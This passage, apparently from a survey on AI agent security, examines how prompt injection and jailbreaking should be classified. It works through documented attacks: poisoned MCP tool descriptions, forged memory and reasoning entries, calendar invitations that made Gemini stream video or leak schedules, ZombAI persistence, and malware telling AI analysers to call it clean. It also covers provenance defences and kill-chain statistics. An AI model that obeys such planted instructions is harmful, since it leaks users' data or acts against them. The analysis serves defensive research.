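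### The authority of each channel

Damianakis and Psounis summarise how vendors intend models to rank the text they read:

| Authority | Channels |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The maker's hard rules and safety training |
| Full | The platform's system prompt |
| High | The operator's prompt and tool definitions |
| Medium | The user's messages and settings |
| Low or none, depending on the vendor | The model's earlier replies and working notes |
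| None | Tool outputs, web pages, retrieved documents, messages from subagents, tool descriptions supplied through the Model Context Protocol, automatically extracted memories, uploaded files, and text quoted in a user's message |

This ranking doesn't closely follow the line between conversation and data. If a user quotes somebody, one message contains text from two rows. Tool definitions generally rank high but have no authority when they arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Memory also appears in two places, since a setting the user chose has the user's authority, while a note that software extracted from past sessions has none. In these cases, authority depends on who wrote the text, and the channel is only a rough guide to that.

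Companies rank the model's earlier replies differently. OpenAI gives them no authority, which makes sense because developers can send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. Anthropic lets the content of a message affect how much trust it gets. If part of a user's message claims to come from the operator, Claude should normally give it only a user's level of trust. But Claude can be less wary if the text asks it to be more cautious, for example by not swearing, because it would follow that request from a user anyway.

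### Tool descriptions

An agent learns what its tools do from short descriptions, usually written by the tools' developers. OpenAI puts these descriptions in a system or developer message, alongside the operator's own instructions. This makes sense for tools the operator built, but users can also connect an agent to strangers' tools through MCP. Zhang and colleagues put the number of public MCP servers at more than 10,000.

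In tool poisoning, an attacker hides an instruction in one of these descriptions. A currency converter's description, for example, might tell the agent to send the user's address book somewhere before doing anything else. The model reads this even if it never calls the converter. The instruction counts as the operator's if judged by its position in the context, but as an indirect injection if judged by its origin, since a stranger wrote it and the user is the victim. Under the MCP specification, trust depends on origin, and software should distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server.

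An agent has to give a tool's description some authority, because it can't use the tool without following instructions such as how to write a date. Whoever connects a tool lets its developer decide only how agents should call it.

### Messages between agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to subagents. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, these are other copies of Claude working in parallel. Anthropic treats the agent that hands out the work as the operator or user of its subagents, so the subagents should follow its instructions, but it should treat their replies only as information.

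Suppose the lead agent reads a web page containing a planted order, mistakes the order for part of its task, and passes it to a subagent. The subagent receives it through its normal channel from an agent entitled to instruct it, so it can rank its sources correctly and still do what the attacker wanted. An investigator who looked only at the subagent's context would see an ordinary request, or perhaps a direct injection. They would have to look at the lead agent's context to see that the injection was indirect. Finding the origin also affects the choice of remedy, because training the subagent to rank its sources better wouldn't help.

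### Uploaded files and quoted text

Users choose the files they upload but often haven't written them. Anthropic says that when a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to help, but shouldn't simply obey them.

By default, OpenAI treats only unquoted plain text in a typed message as the user's own instructions, so quotation marks can determine whether a sentence carries the user's authority. Text in the user role may also have been written by someone or something other than the user, because OpenAI also describes this role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

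People also paste text without quotation marks. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article of productivity tips and asks for help summarising it for colleagues. The message ends with a postscript containing an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (US social security number) and forward any matches. The assistant should draft the summary and ask whether the user wants the search. The postscript probably came from a web page, and asking is the surest way to find out whether the user wrote it.

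### Reasoning from another conversation

Models that reason before answering sometimes receive that reasoning again later in the conversation. Ye and colleagues showed that models may trust forged reasoning if it sounds like their own. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can misuse genuine reasoning too.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide their models' full reasoning from customers without having to store it. They send it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. A tag in the block lets the company check that nobody has altered it. But Panfilov and colleagues found that models accepted blocks from other sessions and other users, and in many cases from other models made by the same company. An attacker could therefore insert reasoning from a different conversation,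 and the model would treat it as its own earlier thinking.

A user could do this to get past a refusal, which would be a jailbreak. An outsider could also hide instructions in a block in a published log of an agent's work. A developer who reused the log would then be the victim of an injection they couldn't read. Such logs are in circulation, and Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from public repositories. Both attacks use the same channel, and neither "conversation" nor "data" describes it well.

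Knowing the author doesn't resolve the problem either. The tag is evidence that one of the company's models wrote the block, but it doesn't establish that the model wrote it for this user in this conversation. Companies could accept each block only in the conversation that produced it, but most chose to allow wider reuse, which lets customers switch models without losing the reasoning so far.

Some agents also keep records of their reasoning in long-term storage. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, forged entries in these records. One of their agents had to check patients' data before importing it into a clinical database. According to the forged entries, an earlier system had already done the checks, and later forgeries cited the first ones as precedent. Across three kinds of agent and three models, the attack succeeded in up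 to 100% of trials when the agent had no defence.

These forged entries contain no instructions, so definitions of prompt injection that require one exclude them and count them as lies, like false claims on a CV. But the entries exploit misplaced trust in a source, just as an injected command does. An agent would have good reason to check the same claim in a stranger's email, but it skips the check here because it takes the forged entry for its own record.

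### A web page that becomes a user's preference

Memory is the hardest channel to classify because software rewrites text before storing it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, describes the process with two operations. When session t ends, the software updates the memory M using τₜ, the record of everything that happened in the session:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ).

Before each session, it retrieves the memories that seem relevant to the new task, xₜ:

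cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ).

The benchmark's attacker alters a tool result in one session but doesn't touch the user's requests, the memory software or any later results. The altered result can still reach a later session because it is part of τₜ, so the update U can turn it into a memory and the retrieval step ρ can bring it back.

Suppose a travel blog recommends a certain booking agency, and a user asks an agent to summarise the blog:

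| Step | What the text now says | Label by latest channel | Label by origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the blog | Sensible business travellers book through the agency | Data | Data |
| The agent writes a summary | Business travellers should book through the agency | The model's own words | Data |
| The software saves a note | The user books business trips through the agency | Memory | Data |
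| A month later, the user asks for a flight, and the software loads the note among the user's preferences | The same | Conversation | Data |

The agent then books through the agency. The preference for that agency should be labeled by its origin, a stranger's web page, because the user never expressed it. Labeling it by the latest channel would make it look as if nothing went wrong and the agent had followed its user's preference. If the blogger planted the recommendation to get this result, it was an indirect injection that took effect a month later.

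*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October 2026 survey, calls the loss of the blog's name "attribution removal" and the change from a recommendation to an established fact "status promotion". A third change, "scope broadening", would occur if the note came to cover family holidays too. Once the source is gone, later parts of the system can still read the claim but can't distinguish a user's preference from a web page's contents or the model's own guess.

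*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often attacks of this kind succeed. In its example, a web page contains an instruction to resume a certain workflow in future, and the memory records this as the user's own workflow. When Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, wrote the memories, 93% of attacks in synthetic scenarios led to an unauthorised action. In scenarios based on the AgentDojo benchmark, 49% did.

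Every attack succeeded in both tests when the original text was stored unchanged, so rewriting weakened some attacks. But rewriting also removed wording that a filter might recognise, and applying a prompt-injection filter to the rewritten memories left both success rates unchanged. Even in AgentDojo scenarios where few attacks succeeded, at least 95.8% of the memories presented outside content as something like the user's history. The instructions for writing these memories didn't mention tracking sources, so the figures come from a careless design and may not apply to commercial products.

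But real products have had this problem. Karamchandani and colleagues cite SpAIware, an attack that used indirect injection to write entries into ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI took more than two months to patch it. OWASP now lists "memory and context poisoning" as a separate risk for agents.

An agent can lose track of sources even without a memory feature. When a session gets too long for a model's context, the software replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) followed untrusted text through this step in released coding agents until it caused a harmful action. It argues that compaction is harder to police than memory because a memory manager chooses what to save, so designers can add a check there, while a summariser has to process everything. The paper also treats the loss of sources as inherent in summarising. That may be too pessimistic,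 since software could summarise the user's messages and the tool outputs separately, although any conclusion the agent drew from both would still have mixed origins.

### What tracking origin requires

Software can usually identify where text came from when it arrives, because it made the tool call that fetched it. It is harder to keep track of that source as a model rewrites the text, and then to work out which text led to an action. Siu and colleagues include both steps among their oracle functions, and point out that a system would have to infer the answers from the workings of a neural network.

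Xu and colleagues propose a rule that avoids some of this inference. Rewriting may preserve information but must not raise its authority. If a claim q in memory m rests on the observations oᵢ, then

auth(q, m) ≤ min auth(oᵢ).

The scale runs from unknown sources, through external text, trusted tools and the user's history, up to things the user has confirmed and the system itself. An agent may look something up based on external text, but it needs the user's recorded confirmation to make a purchase, change a password or do anything else with outside effects. The software stores the labels separately from the memory's text, so a note can't gain authority by including the words "user-confirmed". Under this rule, the travel agent could look up the agency's prices but couldn't buy a ticket from it until the user agreed.

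In Xu and colleagues' tests, no unauthorised high-risk action was carried out. The rule almost guarantees this when the labels are correct, so the more informative result is that actions the user had confirmed still worked. Xu and colleagues assume that attackers can't write labels, whereas Karamchandani and colleagues assume that they can, for example through a compromised plugin. Karamchandani and colleagues' forged entries were labelled as verified and written by the agent, and a simple check of the source did not block them.

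Karamchandani and colleagues added a detector that looks for structural signs of forgery. It cut the attack's success rate to as low as 0% and flagged none of 326 genuine records. They left testing against attackers with full knowledge of the system for future work. Nasr and colleagues' results against published defences suggest that such attackers could succeed much more often.

Several systems from 2026 record origin in some form, but they don't all record the same thing:

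- *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores which agent wrote each memory, the protocol it used, a trust score, and a history of changes. If the user's own agent saved the travel note, the record would correctly name that agent and wouldn't necessarily mention the blog.
- MemLineage attaches a cryptographic signature to each memory. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) objects that this catches unsigned entries but misses a malicious rule that the agent itself saved from a planted compliance document.
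- The system in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) labels each memory by the channel it arrived on. A program can lower the trust level of what it writes but can't raise it above its own.
- *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) ties a memory's authority to its original source, which a trusted monitor records, so that an agent can't change it by rewriting the text.

The first two mainly identify who wrote the entry, which isn't enough when an honest agent copies from a deceptive page. The last comes closest to what the travel example needs. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that existing prompt-injection defences only partly cover memory poisoning, and that saving and retrieving memories more freely makes agents more capable but also easier to attack.

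Even with perfect tracking of sources, an agent wouldn't know what to believe. *Utility Under Attack* points out that a memory from an untrusted source may be accurate, and one from a trusted source may be wrong. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* criticizes MemLineage as too strict because legitimate information from untrusted sources can never lead to an action. A user who liked the blog's advice would want some way to adopt it.

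### Who wrote this, and with what authority

An attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, shows why who wrote an instruction is a separate question from whether it has authority. In July 2026, the security firm Manifold Security reported that other extensions could hijack Claude for Chrome, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). Claude for Chrome ran one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it didn't check that a person had made the click. Another extension could forge the click with six lines of code and get Claude to read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, and critical if the user had let Claude act without asking.

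The tasks were built in, so the attacker didn't have to write any instructions for the model. The request seemed to come from the user, and its wording presumably came from Anthropic, which the model had good reason to trust. But the user hadn't given permission to run the task at that moment. The replayed reasoning has a similar problem, because a trusted author's text appears where nobody with authority put it.

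For agents, the question should be who wrote the text and with what authority, rather than whether it is data or conversation. The authority should decide the label. Authorship is evidence of authority, but a user can delegate some decisions to a stranger's recipe, and an attacker can misuse text from a trusted author. The poisoned tool description, the order relayed by a lead agent and the travel note arrive through different channels, but each lets a stranger exercise authority that nobody granted.

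It is still useful to record the channel an attack came through, because engineers can use it to decide where to put a check. Damianakis and Psounis treat memory, tool descriptions and messages between agents as new channels for familiar kinds of attack. The definition of jailbreaking needs less revision, because the model maker's rules apply no matter who wrote the text.

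## Attacks that combine injection and jailbreaking over several steps

A multi-step attack on an agent can include both prompt injection and jailbreaking. Brodt and colleagues argue that the two usually relate in this way, with injection getting the attacker's text into the context and jailbreaking then removing the limits that would stop the model from acting on it. On this view, the terms name successive stages of one attack, so neither is a kind of the other and both labels can apply.

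The idea comes from the kill chain, a list of the stages of an attack, from getting in to doing damage. Security teams find such lists useful because blocking any one stage stops an attacker who needs them all. Brodt and colleagues adapted theirs from the Cyber Kill Chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. They apply it to what they call promptware, prompts that work like malware. Their first version, in January 2026, had five stages. In a revision dated 10 February, they made reconnaissance and command and control separate stages, bringing the total to seven.

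### The calendar invitation

One of their main examples is an attack on Google's Gemini assistant. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that a stranger could use a calendar invitation to make someone's phone stream video of them. (Ben Nassi is also an author of the kill chain.)

The attacker needs only the victim's email address. They send an invitation with instructions in its title, and Google Calendar may add it automatically, depending on the victim's settings. When the victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings, Gemini reads the title, including the instructions that its job is now to open links and that it should open a certain Zoom address when the user next says something like "thanks". When the victim thanks Gemini for the list of meetings, the phone opens Zoom and starts streaming to the attacker.

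Waiting for the user to say "thanks" gets around one of Google's safeguards. Gemini's main model, the orchestrator, plans the work and delegates parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, the phone and so on. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, so a hijacked calendar agent can't start the phone agent. But the orchestrator reads whatever the calendar agent returns, so the attacker could use the planted title to tell the orchestrator to start the phone agent in response to the user's next message.

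The table gives the seven stages and what Brodt and colleagues find at each of them in this attack.

| Stage | What the attacker does | In the calendar attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access (prompt injection) | Gets text into the model's context | Gemini reads the invitation's title |
| Privilege escalation (jailbreaking) | Gets past limits on what the model will do | The title gives Gemini a new role as an opener of links |
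| Reconnaissance | Finds out what tools and data the model can reach | None |
| Persistence | Keeps the text where the model will read it again | The invitation stays in the calendar |
| Command and control | Sends the hijacked model new orders | None |
| Lateral movement | Spreads to other apps, devices or people | Gemini opens Zoom |
| Actions on objective | Causes the intended harm | The phone streams video of the user |

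This attack has five of the seven stages, and no case that Brodt and colleagues examined has more.

### The evidence from 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues coded 36 "prominent" studies and incidents from 2023 to January 2026 in the same way. They don't explain how they chose the 36 or how they decided whether a stage was present. Judging by their references, about a third of the cases are demonstrations by one researcher, Johann Rehberger, and three more come from Nassi and collaborators. Researchers who want a vendor to take a flaw seriously have good reason to push an attack as far as it will go, so these cases may have more stages than criminals' attacks.

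The paper gives three different figures for how many cases span four or more stages. The abstract has at least 21, and the introduction has at least 15. The paper's own breakdown by period adds up to 22:

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 71% |
| Total | 36 | 22 | 61% |

The figure of 15 in the introduction covers only the latest period. "At least 21" is true, but the actual count is 22. Other papers have begun to repeat 21 as an exact count, including *ChainWatch* (2026), which proposes a detector for multi-step attacks.

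Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown from two or three stages to "routinely" four or more. This trend is plausible, since agents now have more tools and memory to exploit, but the sample is small, with only three cases from 2023. Of the 21 cases since the start of 2025, 15 reached at least four stages, compared with about 12 if the 2024 rate had held. Brodt and colleagues also call persistence and lateral movement standard components of these attacks, but persistence appears in 12 of those 21 cases and lateral movement in 8. Only two of all 36 cases involved command and control through prompts.

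The coding also seems to leave a lot to judgement. Rehberger's demonstration against Claude's computer-use feature has all five stages then listed in the first version of the paper, but four in the revision. The privilege escalation in the calendar attack is described in one place as the delay before the link opens, and in another as the new role that the title gives Gemini. With only 36 cases, a few decisions like these could change the totals noticeably.

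### How many of the attacks needed a jailbreak

Brodt and colleagues concede that injection alone is enough if the planted text asks for something "the model would perform anyway". This matters because agents are built to do things like open links and send messages. If most attacks ask only for such actions, jailbreaking is needed only occasionally and is not the second stage of a typical attack.

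In their coding, only three cases have a privilege escalation entry that plainly describes getting past a model's safety training, although 33 of the 36 have some entry under that heading, which makes jailbreaking look almost universal. The three are Morris II, a worm that spreads between email assistants; APwT, an earlier attack from Nassi's group; and ArtPrompt, which hides forbidden words in pictures made of keyboard characters. Even Morris II is debatable, because it used role play to make an assistant copy the attacker's text and include private data in outgoing mail, and role play can serve an injection as well as a jailbreak.

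A fourth candidate is AgentFlayer, an attack on the coding tool Cursor. The attacker plants a support ticket asking the agent to look for "apples", defined as strings that begin the way secret access keys do. According to Brodt and colleagues, this disguise gets past safety training that would otherwise make the agent refuse to look for keys. If so, AgentFlayer needed a jailbreak, and the total is three or four out of 36.

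Most of the other entries do not describe jailbreaking. The first version of the paper listed seven attacks, and the escalation in four of them was "instruction override", the original form of prompt injection. In the calendar attack, Gemini opened a Zoom link, which it would do for any user who asked. The attacker got around Google's limit on starting agents, but that limit is a feature of one product, not a safety rule.

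Removing these entries would also lower the headline figure. If privilege escalation counted as a stage only in the three clear jailbreaks, the nine attacks with five stages would still have at least four. Of the 13 attacks with exactly four stages, at most six would keep all four, since only the three clear jailbreaks and the three attacks with no escalation entry would be unaffected. The rest would drop to three. The number of attacks with four or more stages would therefore fall from 22 to between 9 and 15.

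Brodt and colleagues count many jailbreaks because of where they draw the line between the stages. They consider initial access complete once the hostile text is in the context, even if the model then ignores it. Nearly every successful attack then also needs something that makes the model obey the text, and they classify this as jailbreaking. Damianakis and Psounis instead define injection as overriding a trusted instruction. Brodt and colleagues also list StruQ and Spotlighting as defences against privilege escalation, although other researchers designed both to stop injection.

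Wang and colleagues treat the injection itself as the escalation, because by imitating trusted text, untrusted text gains privileges that its author never had. This is close to what security engineers usually mean by privilege escalation. The stranger who sent the invitation had no right to open anything on the victim's phone, but gained the assistant's permissions as soon as Gemini followed the instruction in the title.

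Brodt and colleagues knowingly use the term differently. For them, privilege is a model's willingness to use abilities it was trained to withhold. By that definition, the calendar attack seems to involve no escalation, since nobody trained Gemini not to open links. They could reply that Gemini was also trained not to follow instructions in calendar entries, so following one counts as escalation. But then every successful injection against a model with such training would also be a jailbreak, and the scheme's first two stages would no longer be distinct.

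McHugh (2026) tries to fix this in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* by splitting privilege escalation into two types. Alignment bypass gets a model to do something it would otherwise refuse. Capability abuse gets an agent to misuse permissions it already has, with no refusal to overcome. An attack may involve either, both or neither. McHugh classes EchoLeak mainly as capability abuse, because Microsoft's Copilot already had access to the data that the attacker stole.

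This split gives a more sensible count of jailbreaks, but it doesn't separate safety rules from application rules. McHugh's alignment bypass includes getting past a system prompt, so it would cover a customer who persuades a shop's bot to praise a rival. It also includes telling a model to act when the user says thanks. The calendar attack could therefore count as alignment bypass too, although McHugh uses its takeover of Zoom to illustrate capability abuse.

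A different invitation in the study by Nassi and colleagues probably did need a jailbreak. Its title made Google Assistant tell the user, falsely, that a medical test had found a disease, and then say that it hated them and wished them dead. Makers generally train their models not to abuse users this way. As in the Zoom attack, the text came in through an invitation and the assistant misjudged its source. But in the Zoom attack the assistant did something it would normally do for its user, while here it said something it should not say to anyone.

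### Attacks in another order

Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time. Zhang and colleagues describe jailbreaking, injection and attacks on agents as partly independent, and say that the dates in their timeline don't imply a required order. McHugh also treats the stages as optional and in no fixed order.

The calendar attack doesn't follow the order of the kill chain. The invitation was already in the calendar before Gemini read it, so persistence came before initial access. Gemini also read the whole title at once, including the new role, the instruction to wait for a keyword and the link. The "stages" of access and escalation are parts of one short text that serve different purposes, and a defender would have no time to step in between them.

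In other attacks, injection happens again after the later stages. In Rehberger's ChatGPT ZombAI attack, from October 2024, a web page got ChatGPT to save an instruction in its memory. At the start of each new conversation, this instruction sent ChatGPT to a GitHub page to collect new instructions. Each visit was a new indirect injection, because it brought more hostile text from outside into the context, and it came after the supposed escalation and persistence. Morris II also repeats injection, because every infected email has to hijack the next person's assistant from the start.

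A jailbreak can also come before an injection. Suppose a user jailbreaks their agent into helping them break into a company's network. The agent then searches for tools and opens a page where a second criminal has planted an instruction to send over the user's saved passwords. If the agent obeys, the user who jailbroke it becomes the victim of an injection. The kill chain describes the progress of one attacker, so it doesn't naturally fit a sequence involving two.

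### Steps that are harmless one at a time

Nassi and colleagues also used two invitations together to steal a user's schedule. In one, they instructed Gemini to begin its reply with a "source" link when the user asked about the calendar, and to add the names of the day's events to the end of the link's address. In the other, they instructed it to open that link when the user said thanks. Opening the link sent the titles of six meetings to a server the researchers controlled.

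Neither action is worrying on its own. Assistants often cite sources and open links, and a link reveals nothing until something opens it. Together, the two actions allow the theft, because the address Gemini opened contained private information it had just added. A model trained to refuse harmful requests would have little to recognise as harmful at either step, so the attacker doesn't need to jailbreak it.

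A thief who asks a model for each part of a fake bank website separately also relies on harmless steps, but that thief is the user. In the calendar theft, a stranger wrote both instructions, so Gemini should have followed neither, however harmless they looked. A model that tracked the sources of its instructions would have stopped the calendar theft at the first step, but it would still have given the user the parts of the website.

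In an essay for the website Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues recommend assuming that hostile text will get in and focusing on stopping the later steps of an attack, for example by restricting what an agent may do. That would help against both invitations and similar attacks. But a team that took "privilege escalation (jailbreaking)" literally might respond to the Zoom attack by training the model to refuse more harmful requests, which would have made no difference.

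### One label per incident, or one per step

A company that receives a report of the Zoom attack could record it as a single item, "indirect prompt injection". This label is correct, and the company can infer from it that the attacker is an outsider, the victim is the user, and the report should go to the people who run the assistant. Single labels also make incidents easy to count from year to year.

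A single label says little about where to intervene, though. For that, the company would have to record the attack step by step:

| Step | What went wrong | Where a defender could act |
|---|---|---|
| The invitation arrives | The calendar accepts it without the user's approval | A setting that admits only known senders |
| The user asks about meetings, and Gemini reads the title | A stranger's text enters the context | A filter on event titles |
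| Gemini takes the title as an instruction | Misplaced trust in a source | Training, or a detector for injections |
| The user says thanks, and Gemini opens the link | The delay defeats the limit on starting agents | A question to the user before acting on outside text |
| Zoom streams video | Gemini can open an app that uses the camera | A question to the user before the camera starts |

None of these steps involves a gap in the safety rules, so the table also answers the question of whether this was a jailbreak.

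Considering each step separately shows how much any one fix can do. The calendar setting, for instance, keeps out strangers but not a boss, a former friend or a spouse, all of whom Nassi and colleagues mention as possible attackers. The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added injection detectors, which act on the third step, and stricter handling of links and more requests for confirmation, which act on the fourth. Nassi and colleagues estimated that measures they proposed would reduce the risk of covert video from critical to medium, but they based this estimate on their own judgement, not on a test.

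The abusive message is also an indirect prompt injection, and its first three steps match those of the Zoom attack, but the shared label hides the need for different defenses. In the next step, Google Assistant speaks the message, which causes the harm. The assistant opens no link, and there is no action for the user to confirm, so two of the fixes for the Zoom attack would not help. Checking what the assistant is about to say could help, and so could better safety training. Recording the incident as "injection and jailbreak" would distinguish it from the Zoom attack, but a defender would still have to work out which step each word referred to.

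Records of an agent's steps can also help catch attacks in progress. The detector in *ChainWatch* sits between an agent and its tools and monitors every call and response. It uses a statistical model to assign the calls to the stages of an attack, then looks for suspicious sequences within a session. A detector like this might flag an agent that reads a calendar and then opens an unfamiliar address containing the names of the events, even though each action is normal on its own. It would have more trouble with an attack like ChatGPT ZombAI, which uses memory to carry instructions from one session to the next. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in agents, notes that an injection may come hours or days before the event that triggers it.

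Labelling each step of an attack takes more work than labelling the whole incident, and analysts will disagree more often. McHugh proposes a record with separate fields for how the text arrived, what kind of escalation it used, what it asked for and in what order, and how the results got back to the attacker. McHugh expects analysts to differ on where one of the attacker's objectives ends and the next begins. The choice of label can be just as uncertain. One of McHugh's examples is malware found in June 2025 that contained text telling any AI system that analysed it to report it as clean. This failed on the models that researchers tried. McHugh records it as a weak attempt at alignment bypass, but it isn't clear that any developer trains its models to refuse to call a file harmless, so it could just as easily be an injection with no jailbreak.

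Readers can always derive a label for a whole incident from a step-by-step record, but they can't recover the steps from the label. For example, they could count an incident as a jailbreak if any of its steps broke a safety rule. Under that rule, three or four of the 36 attacks in the kill chain study would count as jailbreaks, whereas counting the entries under "privilege escalation (jailbreaking)" gives 33.
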